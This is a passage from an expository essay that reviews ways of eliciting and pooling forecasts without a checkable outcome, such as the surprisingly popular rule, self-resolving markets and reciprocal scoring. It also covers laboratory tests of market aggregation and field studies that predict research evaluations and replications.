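In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to pay for one. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40 know that it isn't, but expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is 82% yes and 18% no. Since 40% say no, the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg, whereas a majority vote would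 have picked "yes".

The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know how others go wrong. The MIT laboratory behind the method has worked on questions about art, chess, medical diagnosis and politics, where experts may well have this kind of knowledge. But members of a fringe group can also know that they are unusual. If 10 people in 100 hold a false belief and expect 10% to share it, while the other 90 expect 2%, the average prediction is 2.8%, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. These people don't share a prior, so the example doesn't contradict the theory, but an organiser who can't check the answer may not notice. *Surprising Popularity* counts it as a big advantage over prediction markets that organisers never have to learn the truth, so they could ask about almost anything, even the morality of abortion. They would get an answer whether or not anyone had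 evidence for it.

### A market settled by its last forecast

These methods collect separate answers, and respondents don't get to learn from one another as they would in a market. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market to add this. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and make one forecast each. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and the organiser scores everyone else against the final forecast. If p is the forecast a participant found, q is the one she left and r is the final one, she receives

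r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This method, called a cross-entropy market scoring rule, is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Traders could also buy and sell contracts in the usual way, with a "yes" contract paying 83 cents if the final forecast is 0.83.

Suppose the organiser wants to score 90 people on average and pay the last ten a flat fee. The closing probability is then 1 in 100. Each participant has a 9.6% chance of being among the last ten. Because she doesn't know whether she is, she has a reason to take the forecast seriously even if she turns out to be the last.

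The final forecaster sees everyone's reports, which removes the reason to shade toward the prior but creates a new temptation. A participant can mislead the final forecaster and then collect a payment for having agreed with her. Take the earlier example, with a prior of 0.7 and signals that are right 70% of the time. A participant who saw "yes" should report 0.845, but could pose as someone who saw "no" and report 0.5. Her expected payment depends on how many independent signals the final forecaster has:

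| Final forecaster's own information | Honest report of 0.845 | Posing as "no" with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.057 | 0.087 |
| One signal | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| Two signals | 0.057 | 0.007 |
| The truth itself | 0.057 | −0.205 |

If the final forecaster has no signal of her own, she repeats the last report she saw. The participant then earns more for a large, false move to 0.5 than for a smaller, truthful one to 0.845. Since someone who really saw "no" also reports 0.5, the report is uninformative. If the final forecaster has one independent signal, she starts from the false 0.5 and moves to 0.7 or 0.3. The participant, who believes the claim is probably true, expects her to end up at 0.555 on average, which is far enough from 0.5 that lying has a lower expected payoff than telling the truth.

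Honest participants have the same expected payment in every row, because they can't predict which way better-informed people will revise their forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each further independent signal reduces the influence of a false report, and that honest reporting is an equilibrium when there are enough signals. They pay the last few participants a flat fee because too few signals arrive after theirs.

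### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that participants are rational, are indifferent to risk, and know this about one another. It also requires that they share a prior, as in Ostrovsky's theorem, and know that they do. Without a common prior, a participant can't work out what someone saw from what they reported. A report of 0.6 might come from an optimist who saw "no" or a pessimist who saw "yes".

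Signals must also be independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues found that traders in ordinary markets bet honestly and immediately under this condition. It rules out cases like the two coins, where a signal is uninformative until combined with another. Finally, different signals must lead to different beliefs, and every participant must have some minimum amount of information, but not so much that one signal could settle the question. The minimum ensures that later arrivals weaken the effect of a lie.

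The number of later signals needed also depends on the current forecast. Suppose the forecast has reached 0.99, with the same 70% signals. Someone who saw "yes" should raise it to 0.996 and can expect to earn 0.0021. But she can expect 0.0024 if she poses as someone who saw "no", even if six more signals arrive after hers. One formula in the paper ignores the current forecast and gives six as enough for signals of this accuracy. The formula looks too optimistic near 0 or 1, where a few signals barely change beliefs, and the number needed grows without limit as the forecast approaches either end. The gain from lying is tiny there, and another guarantee in the paper, which only limits that gain, does account for the current forecast. But a market that pools many signals will often end up at such extremes.

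Empty equilibria also exist in this market, but they are less attractive. If everyone repeats the same forecast, everyone after the first participant earns zero because they haven't improved on the previous forecast. The first can do very well, since moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.99 earns 0.64 if everyone then repeats it. The others would earn more than zero by being honest, but once the forecast is close to 0 or 1, they may not earn enough to justify the effort of looking for evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort to future work.

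They also describe an equilibrium in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no". They reasonably think people are very unlikely to coordinate on it by accident, but its existence shows that the payments alone can't distinguish a claim from its opposite. Similarly, if participants' signals were right 30% of the time while everyone believed they were right 70% of the time, the market would pay for the same reports in the same way. The theorem shows how to extract and combine participants' beliefs about what their evidence means, but it assumes those beliefs are correct.

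### Manipulators and shared mistakes

Peter McCluskey, who in 2008 criticised an earlier proposal for markets without a true outcome, considers this design an improvement but still worries about manipulation. If a market settles at its own price, someone can push the price in their preferred direction, and nobody is reliably rewarded for pushing it back. McCluskey estimates that with random stopping, M manipulators among N traders would have an M/N chance of distorting the final rewards, or 5% for five manipulators among 100 traders.

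This counts only the chance that a manipulator comes last. An honest final forecaster also learns from earlier reports and can't tell which are false. A manipulator who poses as someone who saw "no" lowers a forecast that would have been 0.9 to 0.79. Later signals reduce the damage, but enough false reports can still make an honest final forecaster badly wrong.

McCluskey finds the assumption of honest traders more plausible when there is some chance, possibly very small, that the truth will settle the market. In the worked example, however, that chance must exceed about 10.5% for honesty to be the better choice if the final forecaster has no signal. If the final forecaster has one independent signal, honesty is better even when that chance is zero.

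Shared mistakes are harder to deal with because they can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten people have read the same faulty study, which supports the claim, and each treats it as a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If they don't realise they share a source, each raises the forecast, and together they take it from 0.7 to 0.9999. Counting the study once would have raised it only to 0.845. If the organiser scores all ten against the final forecast, they earn a total of 0.36. An ordinary logarithmic market would have charged them a total of 8.1 if the claim turned out to be false.

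If the participants realise that they share a source and everyone is honest, the forecast stops at a sensible 0.845. But then the later participants have no independent signal (the top row of the table), and the first participant earns more by pretending to have seen "no". So a shared source leads either to an overconfident forecast or to a reason to lie.

Using a separate group as the reference wouldn't help if its members had read the same study. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another capable group's forecasts, has the same limitation. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on such methods as limited and mixed, and they hadn't yet tested their own market.

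### Paying people to publish their evidence

A final forecast of 0.9999 doesn't show whether ten studies support it or one. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, show that participants' beliefs about how much their evidence overlaps can matter as much as the evidence itself. In their example, exactly one of three explanations, H, A and B, is true, and all are equally likely at first. One expert has ruled out A and another has ruled out B, so each gives H a probability of 1/2, and they tell each other these numbers. If they correctly assume that they have ruled out different explanations, both conclude that H is certain. If they wrongly assume that they have the same evidence, they stay at 1/2. If they are unsure how much their evidence overlaps and treat every degree of overlap as equally likely, they reach 0.69.

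Osipov and Osipov therefore combine a self-resolving market with a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money, which the organiser can later exchange for real rewards. Trading ends after a period of inactivity, and a random draw then settles the market as "yes" with probability equal to the final price. The organiser invites everyone to publish their evidence and to trade as if the truth would settle the market.

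An expert can profit by trading first and publishing afterwards. In the example, the price of H starts at 33 cents. The first expert buys, then posts the evidence against A, which raises the price to 50 cents. The second buys at that price, then posts the evidence against B, which raises it to a dollar. Neither has to guess what the other knows. The paper proves that if each piece of evidence only rules out ways for the hypothesis to be false, or only rules out ways for it to be true, trading continues until the evidence settles the question or all of it is public. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by the same authors, makes a similar argument without assuming that experts update by Bayes' rule.

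The main model assumes that experts can prove what they publish, and that unproven claims change nobody's mind. It also assumes that there are enough traders without private information to keep the price in line with the public evidence, and that no trader is rich enough to overpower them. The assumption about proof is the hardest to meet in science, where other experts often find a study convincing before anyone discovers what is wrong with it. Someone who buys "yes" and then posts such a study makes money when the price rises, and the random draw will probably pay them too.

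Outsiders can check the published evidence. If ten traders cite the same study in the chat, a reader can see that they share a source and look for flaws in it. The reader couldn't do this with only the ten forecasts.

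## Laboratory and randomised tests of aggregation

The economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran the best-known laboratory experiments on whether prices pool private information. In the first, published in 1982, some traders knew what an asset would pay and the others didn't. Prices moved close to the true value, which suggests that the uninformed traders learned from the prices the informed ones were willing to trade at.

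### Markets in which nobody knows the answer

Plott and Sunder (1988) made the problem harder in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. There were three possible states of the world, and each trader learned of one that had not occurred. Identifying the true state required combining only two different clues, but no trader had more than one.

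An asset's price can show whether traders have pooled their clues. Suppose an asset pays 0, 30 or 120 cents with equal probability, and the true payment is 30. Traders who have ruled out 0 value the asset at 75 cents, and those who have ruled out 120 value it at 15. If everyone relies only on their own clue, the first group buys from the second and pushes the price toward 75 cents. If traders learn from one another's bids, the price goes to 30.

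In one series of markets, a single asset paid every trader the same amount in a given state, and prices came close to the value implied by the combined clues. In another, a single asset paid some traders more than others in the same state, and Plott and Sunder found very little pooling of the clues. The remaining series kept the unequal payments but replaced the single asset with a separate contract for each state, which paid only if that state had occurred, and prices again reflected the combined clues.

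A likely explanation is that, when payments differed, traders who saw a high price for the single asset could not easily tell whether somebody had ruled out a bad state or just stood to earn more from the asset. With a contract for each state, a trader who has ruled out a state will sell its contract at any price above zero, whatever she would earn in the other states, and everyone sees the price fall. Prediction markets usually resemble the designs that worked, since a contract pays everyone the same dollar. But a trader who buys a contract as insurance values a dollar more in some outcomes than in others, which makes prices harder to interpret for the same reason.

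Even the favourable results may not be reliable. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the key experiments and did not find the same strong evidence of pooling. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, the same team concludes that under Plott and Sunder's conditions, prices are very unlikely to fit full pooling better than they fit a model in which traders use only their own clues. They did find robust pooling in a new design that combined features of the original ones. They call information aggregation in asset markets "fragile", which seems right given how much the result depends on the details of the market.

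All of the clues in these experiments were true. The experimenter paid according to the real state, so a trader could profit from her own clue without trusting anyone, but to learn from the price she had to believe that other people were trading on theirs. If experts on a real topic share a false belief, that is like an experimenter giving every trader the same false clue. Pooling such clues perfectly would produce the wrong price, and these experiments can't show how quickly traders would notice.

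### Traders who dislike unknown odds

The odds that a panel will misjudge an AI system are unknown, whereas an experimenter can tell traders the odds of each state in a laboratory market. Economists call unknown odds ambiguity, and many people avoid betting on them. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) shows that this aversion can stop a market from pooling information even when its contract is separable, the condition that guarantees pooling in Ostrovsky's theorem.

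Traders in the main model consider a range of probabilities and evaluate each trade by the worst case in that range. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who leaves the price alone neither gains nor loses. If the price is within her range, moving it would lose money on average under at least one probability in the range, so she leaves it alone.

Their experiment used an imaginary urn of 90 red, green and blue balls. A contract paid 100 if a ball drawn from the urn was red and nothing otherwise. One trader learned only whether the ball was blue, and the other learned only whether it was green, so they could identify a red ball only by combining what they knew. If the urn holds 30 balls of each colour and a red one is drawn, the first trader knows that it isn't blue and reports 50. The second knows that it isn't green and can infer from the first trader's report that it isn't blue, because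 the first would have reported 0 for a blue ball. The second therefore raises the price to 100.

In the ambiguous version, the participants knew only that the urn held between 0 and 30 red balls, and between 20 and 70 of each other colour. After learning that the ball isn't blue, the first trader can put the chance of red anywhere from 0 to 60%. If the price opens at 0, a trader who fears the worst case leaves it there. She would do the same if she had learned that the ball was blue, so the second trader learns nothing. If the price opens at 50, she still leaves it alone, but she would have cut it to 0 if she had learned that the ball was blue. The second trader can therefore tell that it isn't blue and raise the price to 100.

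Galanis and colleagues ran the experiment in Paris with 288 participants, who traded in pairs over 12 rounds. They compared known and unknown odds, two kinds of contract, and opening prices of 0 and 50, with 36 people in each of the eight combinations. For the contract on red with an opening price of 0, the median final price after a red draw was 70 when participants knew the odds and 50 when they didn't (p = 0.001). Unknown odds made no significant difference when the market opened at 50, or after a green or blue draw, when one of the traders knew the answer.

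The theory predicts this pattern, but there are two reasons for caution. When the odds were unknown, the median final price after a red draw was 50 for both opening prices, although in theory the market that opened at 50 should have reached 100. The reported evidence that the opening price matters when the odds are unknown comes from blue draws, where the theory predicts no effect, and is significant only at the 10% level.

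The ambiguous urn also made red seem less likely. If participants considered every permitted mixture equally likely, they would expect about 13 red balls, compared with 30 in the urn with known odds. After learning that the ball isn't blue, a first trader with no ambiguity aversion would then report about 25 instead of 50. Her partner could more easily mistake a report of 25 for a careless one by someone who had seen blue. So some of the drop from 70 to 50 might have happened without any ambiguity aversion.

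Galanis and colleagues also identify contracts they call "strongly separable", for which markets pool traders' information whether or not traders dislike ambiguity. The one they tested paid on red or green, and unknown odds didn't significantly worsen its prices. But the first trader always knew what this contract would pay, so the market only had to spread her knowledge, not combine two people's clues. In their theory, no contract is strongly separable for every way of distributing information among traders.

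The same reasoning applies to an unfamiliar judge. A trader may know whether a claim is true but not know the judge well. She might think the judge has a 45% to 90% chance of approving the claim if it is true, and a 5% to 55% chance if it is false. If the market opens at 50 cents and she judges each trade by its worst case, she won't trade either way, and the price won't reflect what she knows. Publishing the judge's past decisions could narrow both ranges and give her a reason to trade.

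Galanis and colleagues motivate their work with a market on the 2016 Brexit referendum, which closed at a 15% chance of "leave" while the average of polls was almost evenly split. Ambiguity may have contributed, but a single event can't show this, because events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

### Markets against forecaster pools

Forecaster pools avoid some of these problems because each person states a probability, so nobody has to infer it from a trade. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community from 2011, compared the two methods in a randomised experiment. Some volunteers traded in a play-money market, while others stated probabilities and received Brier scores. The questions concerned geopolitical events with clear criteria, such as whether a ruler would lose power.

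In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published a comparison of a prediction market and a forecasting pool. It covered 261 events and more than 2,400 participants, according to the summary in the working-paper version of a study by Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019). The market was more accurate than a simple average of the pool's forecasts, but less accurate than a statistical combination of the same forecasts. The pool did best relative to the market on long-running questions, and near the start and end of each question. A formula that used both prices and stated probabilities from the same people did better still.

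The comparison was somewhat uneven because some people in the pool worked in teams and none of the traders did. Real money might also have made the market more accurate. The result is good evidence that combining forecasts with careful statistical methods works, but weaker evidence that pools are better than markets in general.

The statistical combination gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better track records, and then moved the weighted average away from 50%, which is called extremising. If w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the forecasts, a common version first calculates the weighted average

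m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

and then extremises it:

mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ).

Organisers set the exponent a to the value that would have worked best on past questions. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and larger ones push it toward 0 or 1. Suppose three people forecast 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and the third gets half the total weight because of a good record. The simple average is 0.7, and the weighted average is 0.75. With an exponent of 2, the final forecast is 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.9.

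Extremising can help because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If two people start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.75, their combined evidence justifies 0.9, because multiplying their odds of 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1. Averaging their forecasts gives only 0.75. But if both found the same evidence, 0.75 is right and extremising makes the combined forecast overconfident. The best exponent therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. An exponent that worked on geopolitical questions could be much too large for a topic on which everyone has read the same few papers.

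An unreliable judge also makes extremising risky. If the judge approves 80% of true claims, as in the first section, forecasters who all know that a claim is true should forecast 0.8. Extremising with an exponent of 2 would raise this to 0.94 and worsen the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

The project scored each forecaster against what happened, so nobody in the pool had to guess what the others would say, and shared mistakes eventually became visible. When a judge decides the outcomes, a forecaster who shares the judge's bias builds a better track record than one who is right about the underlying facts, and the formula then gives the biased forecaster more weight.

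### Reciprocal scoring against ordinary scoring

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasts without using the outcome. To test whether this makes forecasts less accurate, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, used it on questions that did have outcomes. In early June 2021 they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. For each quantity, participants gave a median estimate and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained.

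In the ordinary-scoring group, five $100 prizes went to the participants whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had ranked in about the top 2% in earlier tournaments. The control group heard nothing about accuracy, and a lottery decided its prizes. Another 17 superforecasters answered the questions under ordinary scoring.

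Karger and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the control group's scores, so lower numbers are better:

| Group | People | Median error, best estimates | Median error, all percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best estimates, the preregistered main measure, reciprocal and ordinary scoring performed almost identically (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On all percentiles, ordinary scoring was significantly better (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring achieved only about two thirds of ordinary scoring's improvement over the control group.

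That second difference may be weak evidence of what the forecasters knew. The measure adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the actual outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule for percentiles. It penalises forecasters for honestly reporting a wide range, and the best strategy is to give the expected value for all five percentiles. The instructions to the ordinary-scoring group showed how a narrower range could earn a better score. Judging by the groups' median answers, the ordinary-scoring group's ranges were narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. The reciprocal group had no such reason to narrow its ranges, because it had to match the panel's percentiles.

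The main result is therefore encouraging, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The instructions also told the reciprocal group that superforecasters were very accurate and unusually good at avoiding bias, and that being accurate was the best way to win. So the experiment shows that people forecast well when they expect the panel to aim at the truth and to be good at finding it, but it didn't test what they would do if they thought the panel was biased.

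Their mathematical model avoids this problem by assuming that each forecaster's information is right on average. It can be extended to a forecaster who thinks the others are biased. Suppose she believes that a quantity is 100 but expects the panel to say 150. If her payoff falls with the squared distance between her report and each number, and the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, her best report is 140. If she instead shares the panel's bias, she honestly reports 150 and wins. A reader of either report can't tell that 100 was the better estimate.

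### Forecasts of policies that nobody adopted

Karger and colleagues then tried the method on questions whose answers could never be observed. In August 2020 they recruited two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters, who worked for two weeks with no contact between the teams. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's median forecasts.

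The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, with a median estimate of 48,000, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save none that year. Karger and colleagues found later studies that were broadly consistent with the low rankings for contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. The stay-at-home order ranked first among the single policies, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most of those studied.

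The agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, since both could read the same epidemiological models and news reports. The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against reported figures, and they show how large a shared error could be. For 2020 the combined median forecast was 285,000, while the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September, more than the 300,000 that forecasters typically gave as their 95th percentile. Nobody can check the policy rankings in the same way. They could still have been right, since a forecaster can underestimate total deaths and know which policies would prevent most of them.

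An anonymous survey suggests that the payments changed what some people reported. Of the 19 forecasters who completed it, 12 said they had always given their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Seven respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four said they thought the other group might be biased, and three said they themselves might have information the other group lacked.

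Most of the forecasters still said they had been honest, and a difference of 15% wouldn't ruin a broad ranking of policies. But the reasons for misreporting would probably matter more on a topic with a well-known expert consensus. A forecaster who thought the consensus was wrong would know roughly what the other team would say, and would lose money by disagreeing. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely, which would help spread an overlooked article but wouldn't correct a common misreading of it. Researchers have since used reciprocal scoring on long-term risks, including risks from AI.

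### Self-resolving markets in the laboratory

A self-resolving market raises the same worry, because traders earn money by anticipating its final price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will still answer the question as written. Each trader needs to guess what the others will bet on, and the question is the one thing they all see. If they expect each other to answer it as written, they should bet as they would in an ordinary market.

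Their test involved six people and ten rounds. In each round, they randomly assigned three participants to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same imaginary urn, using five random draws that arrived a minute apart. The markets closed at an unannounced time one to two minutes after the last draw. Participants earned points for moving the price toward the true share in the ordinary market and toward the closing price in the self-resolving one.

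The closing prices of the two markets differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The self-resolving market was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary one. A price of 50% every time would have given an error of about 0.10, so participants in both markets were using the draws. Almost all of the difference in accuracy came from the ninth round, in which 28% of the balls were black but the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the errors were about 0.013 and 0.014.

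Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical tests, and present the experiment as a case study. It shows that a self-resolving market can work, but gives little evidence of how often one would. The instructions told participants that the closing price would represent the market's judgement of the chance of drawing a black ball, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams can't rule out that this encouraged people to answer the question. Participants also moved between the two kinds of market, so they may have carried habits from one to the other. In interviews two days later, four of the six clearly understood the difference between the markets. One of them said they hadn't seen what else to do but follow the draws and assume that everyone else was doing the same.

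The self-resolving market worked when participants expected one another to aim at the truth and had no reason to do anything else. Nobody was trying to manipulate the price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams name manipulation as an important case for future work. Each draw was also a fair sample from the urn. A test of shared bias would show everyone the same unrepresentative draws, such as four black balls out of five from an urn in which 28% are black. Over many rounds, participants in the ordinary market might learn from their losses to distrust such draws, but those in the self-resolving market would have no reason to.

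### When participants learn to coordinate

People can also find the equilibria that theorists worry about, in which nobody uses their evidence. In 2014, Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams described a controlled online experiment in which participants repeatedly received private signals and reported them. Payments depended on how participants' reports compared with other players', which was meant to encourage honesty. Many participants instead learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, even in versions where some of those equilibria paid less than honesty or no longer existed. When the payments didn't depend on other people's reports, most participants were consistently honest.

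Other experiments have been more favourable. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's Bayesian truth serum made people more honest in large online surveys. They also mention a 2018 experiment in which 167 people guessed one another's forecasts of film revenues, but that experiment had no control group.

Repetition is one plausible reason for the difference. Participants in the 2014 experiment played many rounds, so they could learn that matching one another was easier than reporting what they saw. The online participants in Karger and colleagues' experiment answered once and had no contact with the panel they were trying to match. A standing panel of experts who meet regularly and know each other's views is closer to the repeated game. Its members wouldn't need to conspire, because if they already know the standard answer in their field, they can all give it and receive full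 payment without looking at any new evidence.

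## Field studies that forecast experts' verdicts

Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate what a fully informed price would be, so field studies compare forecasts with the verdict a judge later gave. The studies below use very different judges: a national assessment of university departments, a statistical test on new data, and a single researcher checking claims in a history book.

### Grading chemistry departments

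In the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert reviewers graded the work that university departments submitted, awarding up to four stars. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran markets on the results for 33 chemistry departments. They averaged each department's stars into a score between 0 and 4, weighting publications at 65%, impact outside academia at 20%, and the research environment at 15%.

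Munafo and colleagues invited researchers and PhD students from chemistry departments across the UK to take part. Only 16 did, each with £30 to bet. For each department they could trade eight contracts, each paying out if the score fell in a particular range, such as 3.00 to 3.25. Before trading, they estimated every score in a survey. The markets ran for two weeks and closed shortly before the results came out.

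Both methods predicted the results well, but so did the scores from the previous assessment in 2008:

| Forecast | Correlation with 2014 scores | Correlation with 2014 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2008 scores | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Anyone who looked up the 2008 results could therefore have ranked the departments about as well as the traders did. But Munafo and colleagues cite a study in which another simple indicator, a department's h-index, only weakly predicted the 2014 results in chemistry. The h-index measures how often other researchers cite a department's papers.

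The market's forecasts were closer to the actual scores than the survey's, but only partly because of the trading. All eight contracts opened at the same price, implying a forecast of 2.75 for every department. More than half of the departments had four or fewer traders, so many forecasts stayed close to 2.75. That happened to be close to the actual scores of the weaker departments, where the market did best relative to the survey. It was too low for Cardiff and East Anglia, which closed at 2.75 and scored 3.29 and 3.27.

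The verdicts may have depended partly on which staff universities chose to submit, and not only on the quality of a department's research. The share of eligible staff submitted ranged from 47% to about 100%, and departments that submitted a smaller share tended to do better than the survey had forecast (a correlation of −0.68). The pattern was much weaker, and not statistically significant, when Munafo and colleagues used the market forecasts instead. One explanation is that the survey respondents were thinking about whole departments, while the reviewers saw only the submitted staff. If so, some of the survey's errors in predicting the verdict did not come from misjudging the departments.

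The high correlation with 2008 is similarly ambiguous, because good departments may have stayed good or reviewers may have kept the same preferences. Peer reviewers often disagree about a piece of work, but a grade that averages many judgements can still be stable from one assessment to the next, whether or not it is accurate.

### Whether published findings replicate

A replication repeats a published study with new data. Researchers agree on a design and a criterion for success, collect the data and run the test. This procedure mostly determines the outcome of a replication market, where traders buy contracts that pay if the finding meets the criterion.

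Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first large set of these markets in 2015, on findings from three psychology journals. Colin Camerer and colleagues followed with markets on experimental economics in 2016 and on social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* in 2018. In 2019, Eskil Forsell and colleagues covered Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the data on 103 findings. The forecasters in all four projects were mainly academics, who read the replication plans, stated probabilities in a survey and then traded for about two weeks.

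Gordon and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was at least 50% and the finding replicated, or below 50% and it didn't:

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber, 2015 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| Forsell, 2019 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
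| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with outcomes but were too optimistic, so low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings that closed below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, as did 25 of the 72 that closed at 50% or above. In the 2016 economics project, someone who forecast that every finding would replicate would have been right as often as the market.

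A simple rule based on p-values does as well as the market on this measure. The p-value of a study is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Gordon and colleagues report that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply that a forecaster who predicted replication only when the p-value was 0.005 or less would have correctly forecast the results for 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the market. The market's prices still carry more information than a yes-or-no rule, because a price of 90% implies a higher chance of replication than a price of 55%. But the rule requires only the original p-value, which traders could also see.

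The claims in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* allow a more direct comparison, because the organisers opened each market at a price calculated from the original p-value. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%. The difference is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them. The average of the five top-ranked forecasters' survey answers was also right 76% of the time. The organisers ranked the forecasters with a surrogate scoring rule, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes and is the kind of correction for a noisy judge that Liu and Chen developed.

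### The gap between market and survey

Gordon and colleagues' market was right about seven more findings than their survey, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The market's average absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, was significantly lower (0.384, compared with 0.423 for the survey). However, absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects an error of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they say 100%. The measure therefore favours extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the survey average with the share of respondents who thought a finding would probably replicate, which is also more extreme than the average, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

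Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, which covered well-known findings in social psychology and decision making. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. The market had a lower absolute error (0.40 against 0.46), but on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, it scored 0.22 against the survey's 0.24, a difference that could easily be chance. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes, and survey forecasts 0.26. Both were again too optimistic, with an average forecast of 70% in the market and 65% in the survey, when 57% of the findings replicated.

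Even a small advantage for the market might not come from trading. In all of these projects, people filled in the survey before they traded, so they had already thought about each finding once. Chandrashekar and colleagues also point out that answering the survey and expecting to trade might have improved the survey forecasts. They recommend randomising the order of the survey and the trading.

Traders quickly revealed most of what they knew. Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour of trading. This fits Chen and colleagues' theory that traders with overlapping evidence should bet immediately, but it could also mean that traders made the easy corrections first.

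### Forecasts for 3,000 papers

The US defence research agency DARPA tried this at a much larger scale in its Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets. Another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their forecasts mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) reports that the teams produced forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. For both teams, a claim that replicated had about a 76% chance of having a higher forecast than one that didn't.

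With only 37 replications, a score of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to tell which method is better. The results do suggest that the earlier accuracy wasn't peculiar to a few famous psychology studies.

SCORE also paid for computer systems to do the same job. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe systems designed to predict what experts would say about each claim. The systems matched the overall spread of the experts' judgements modestly well, but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

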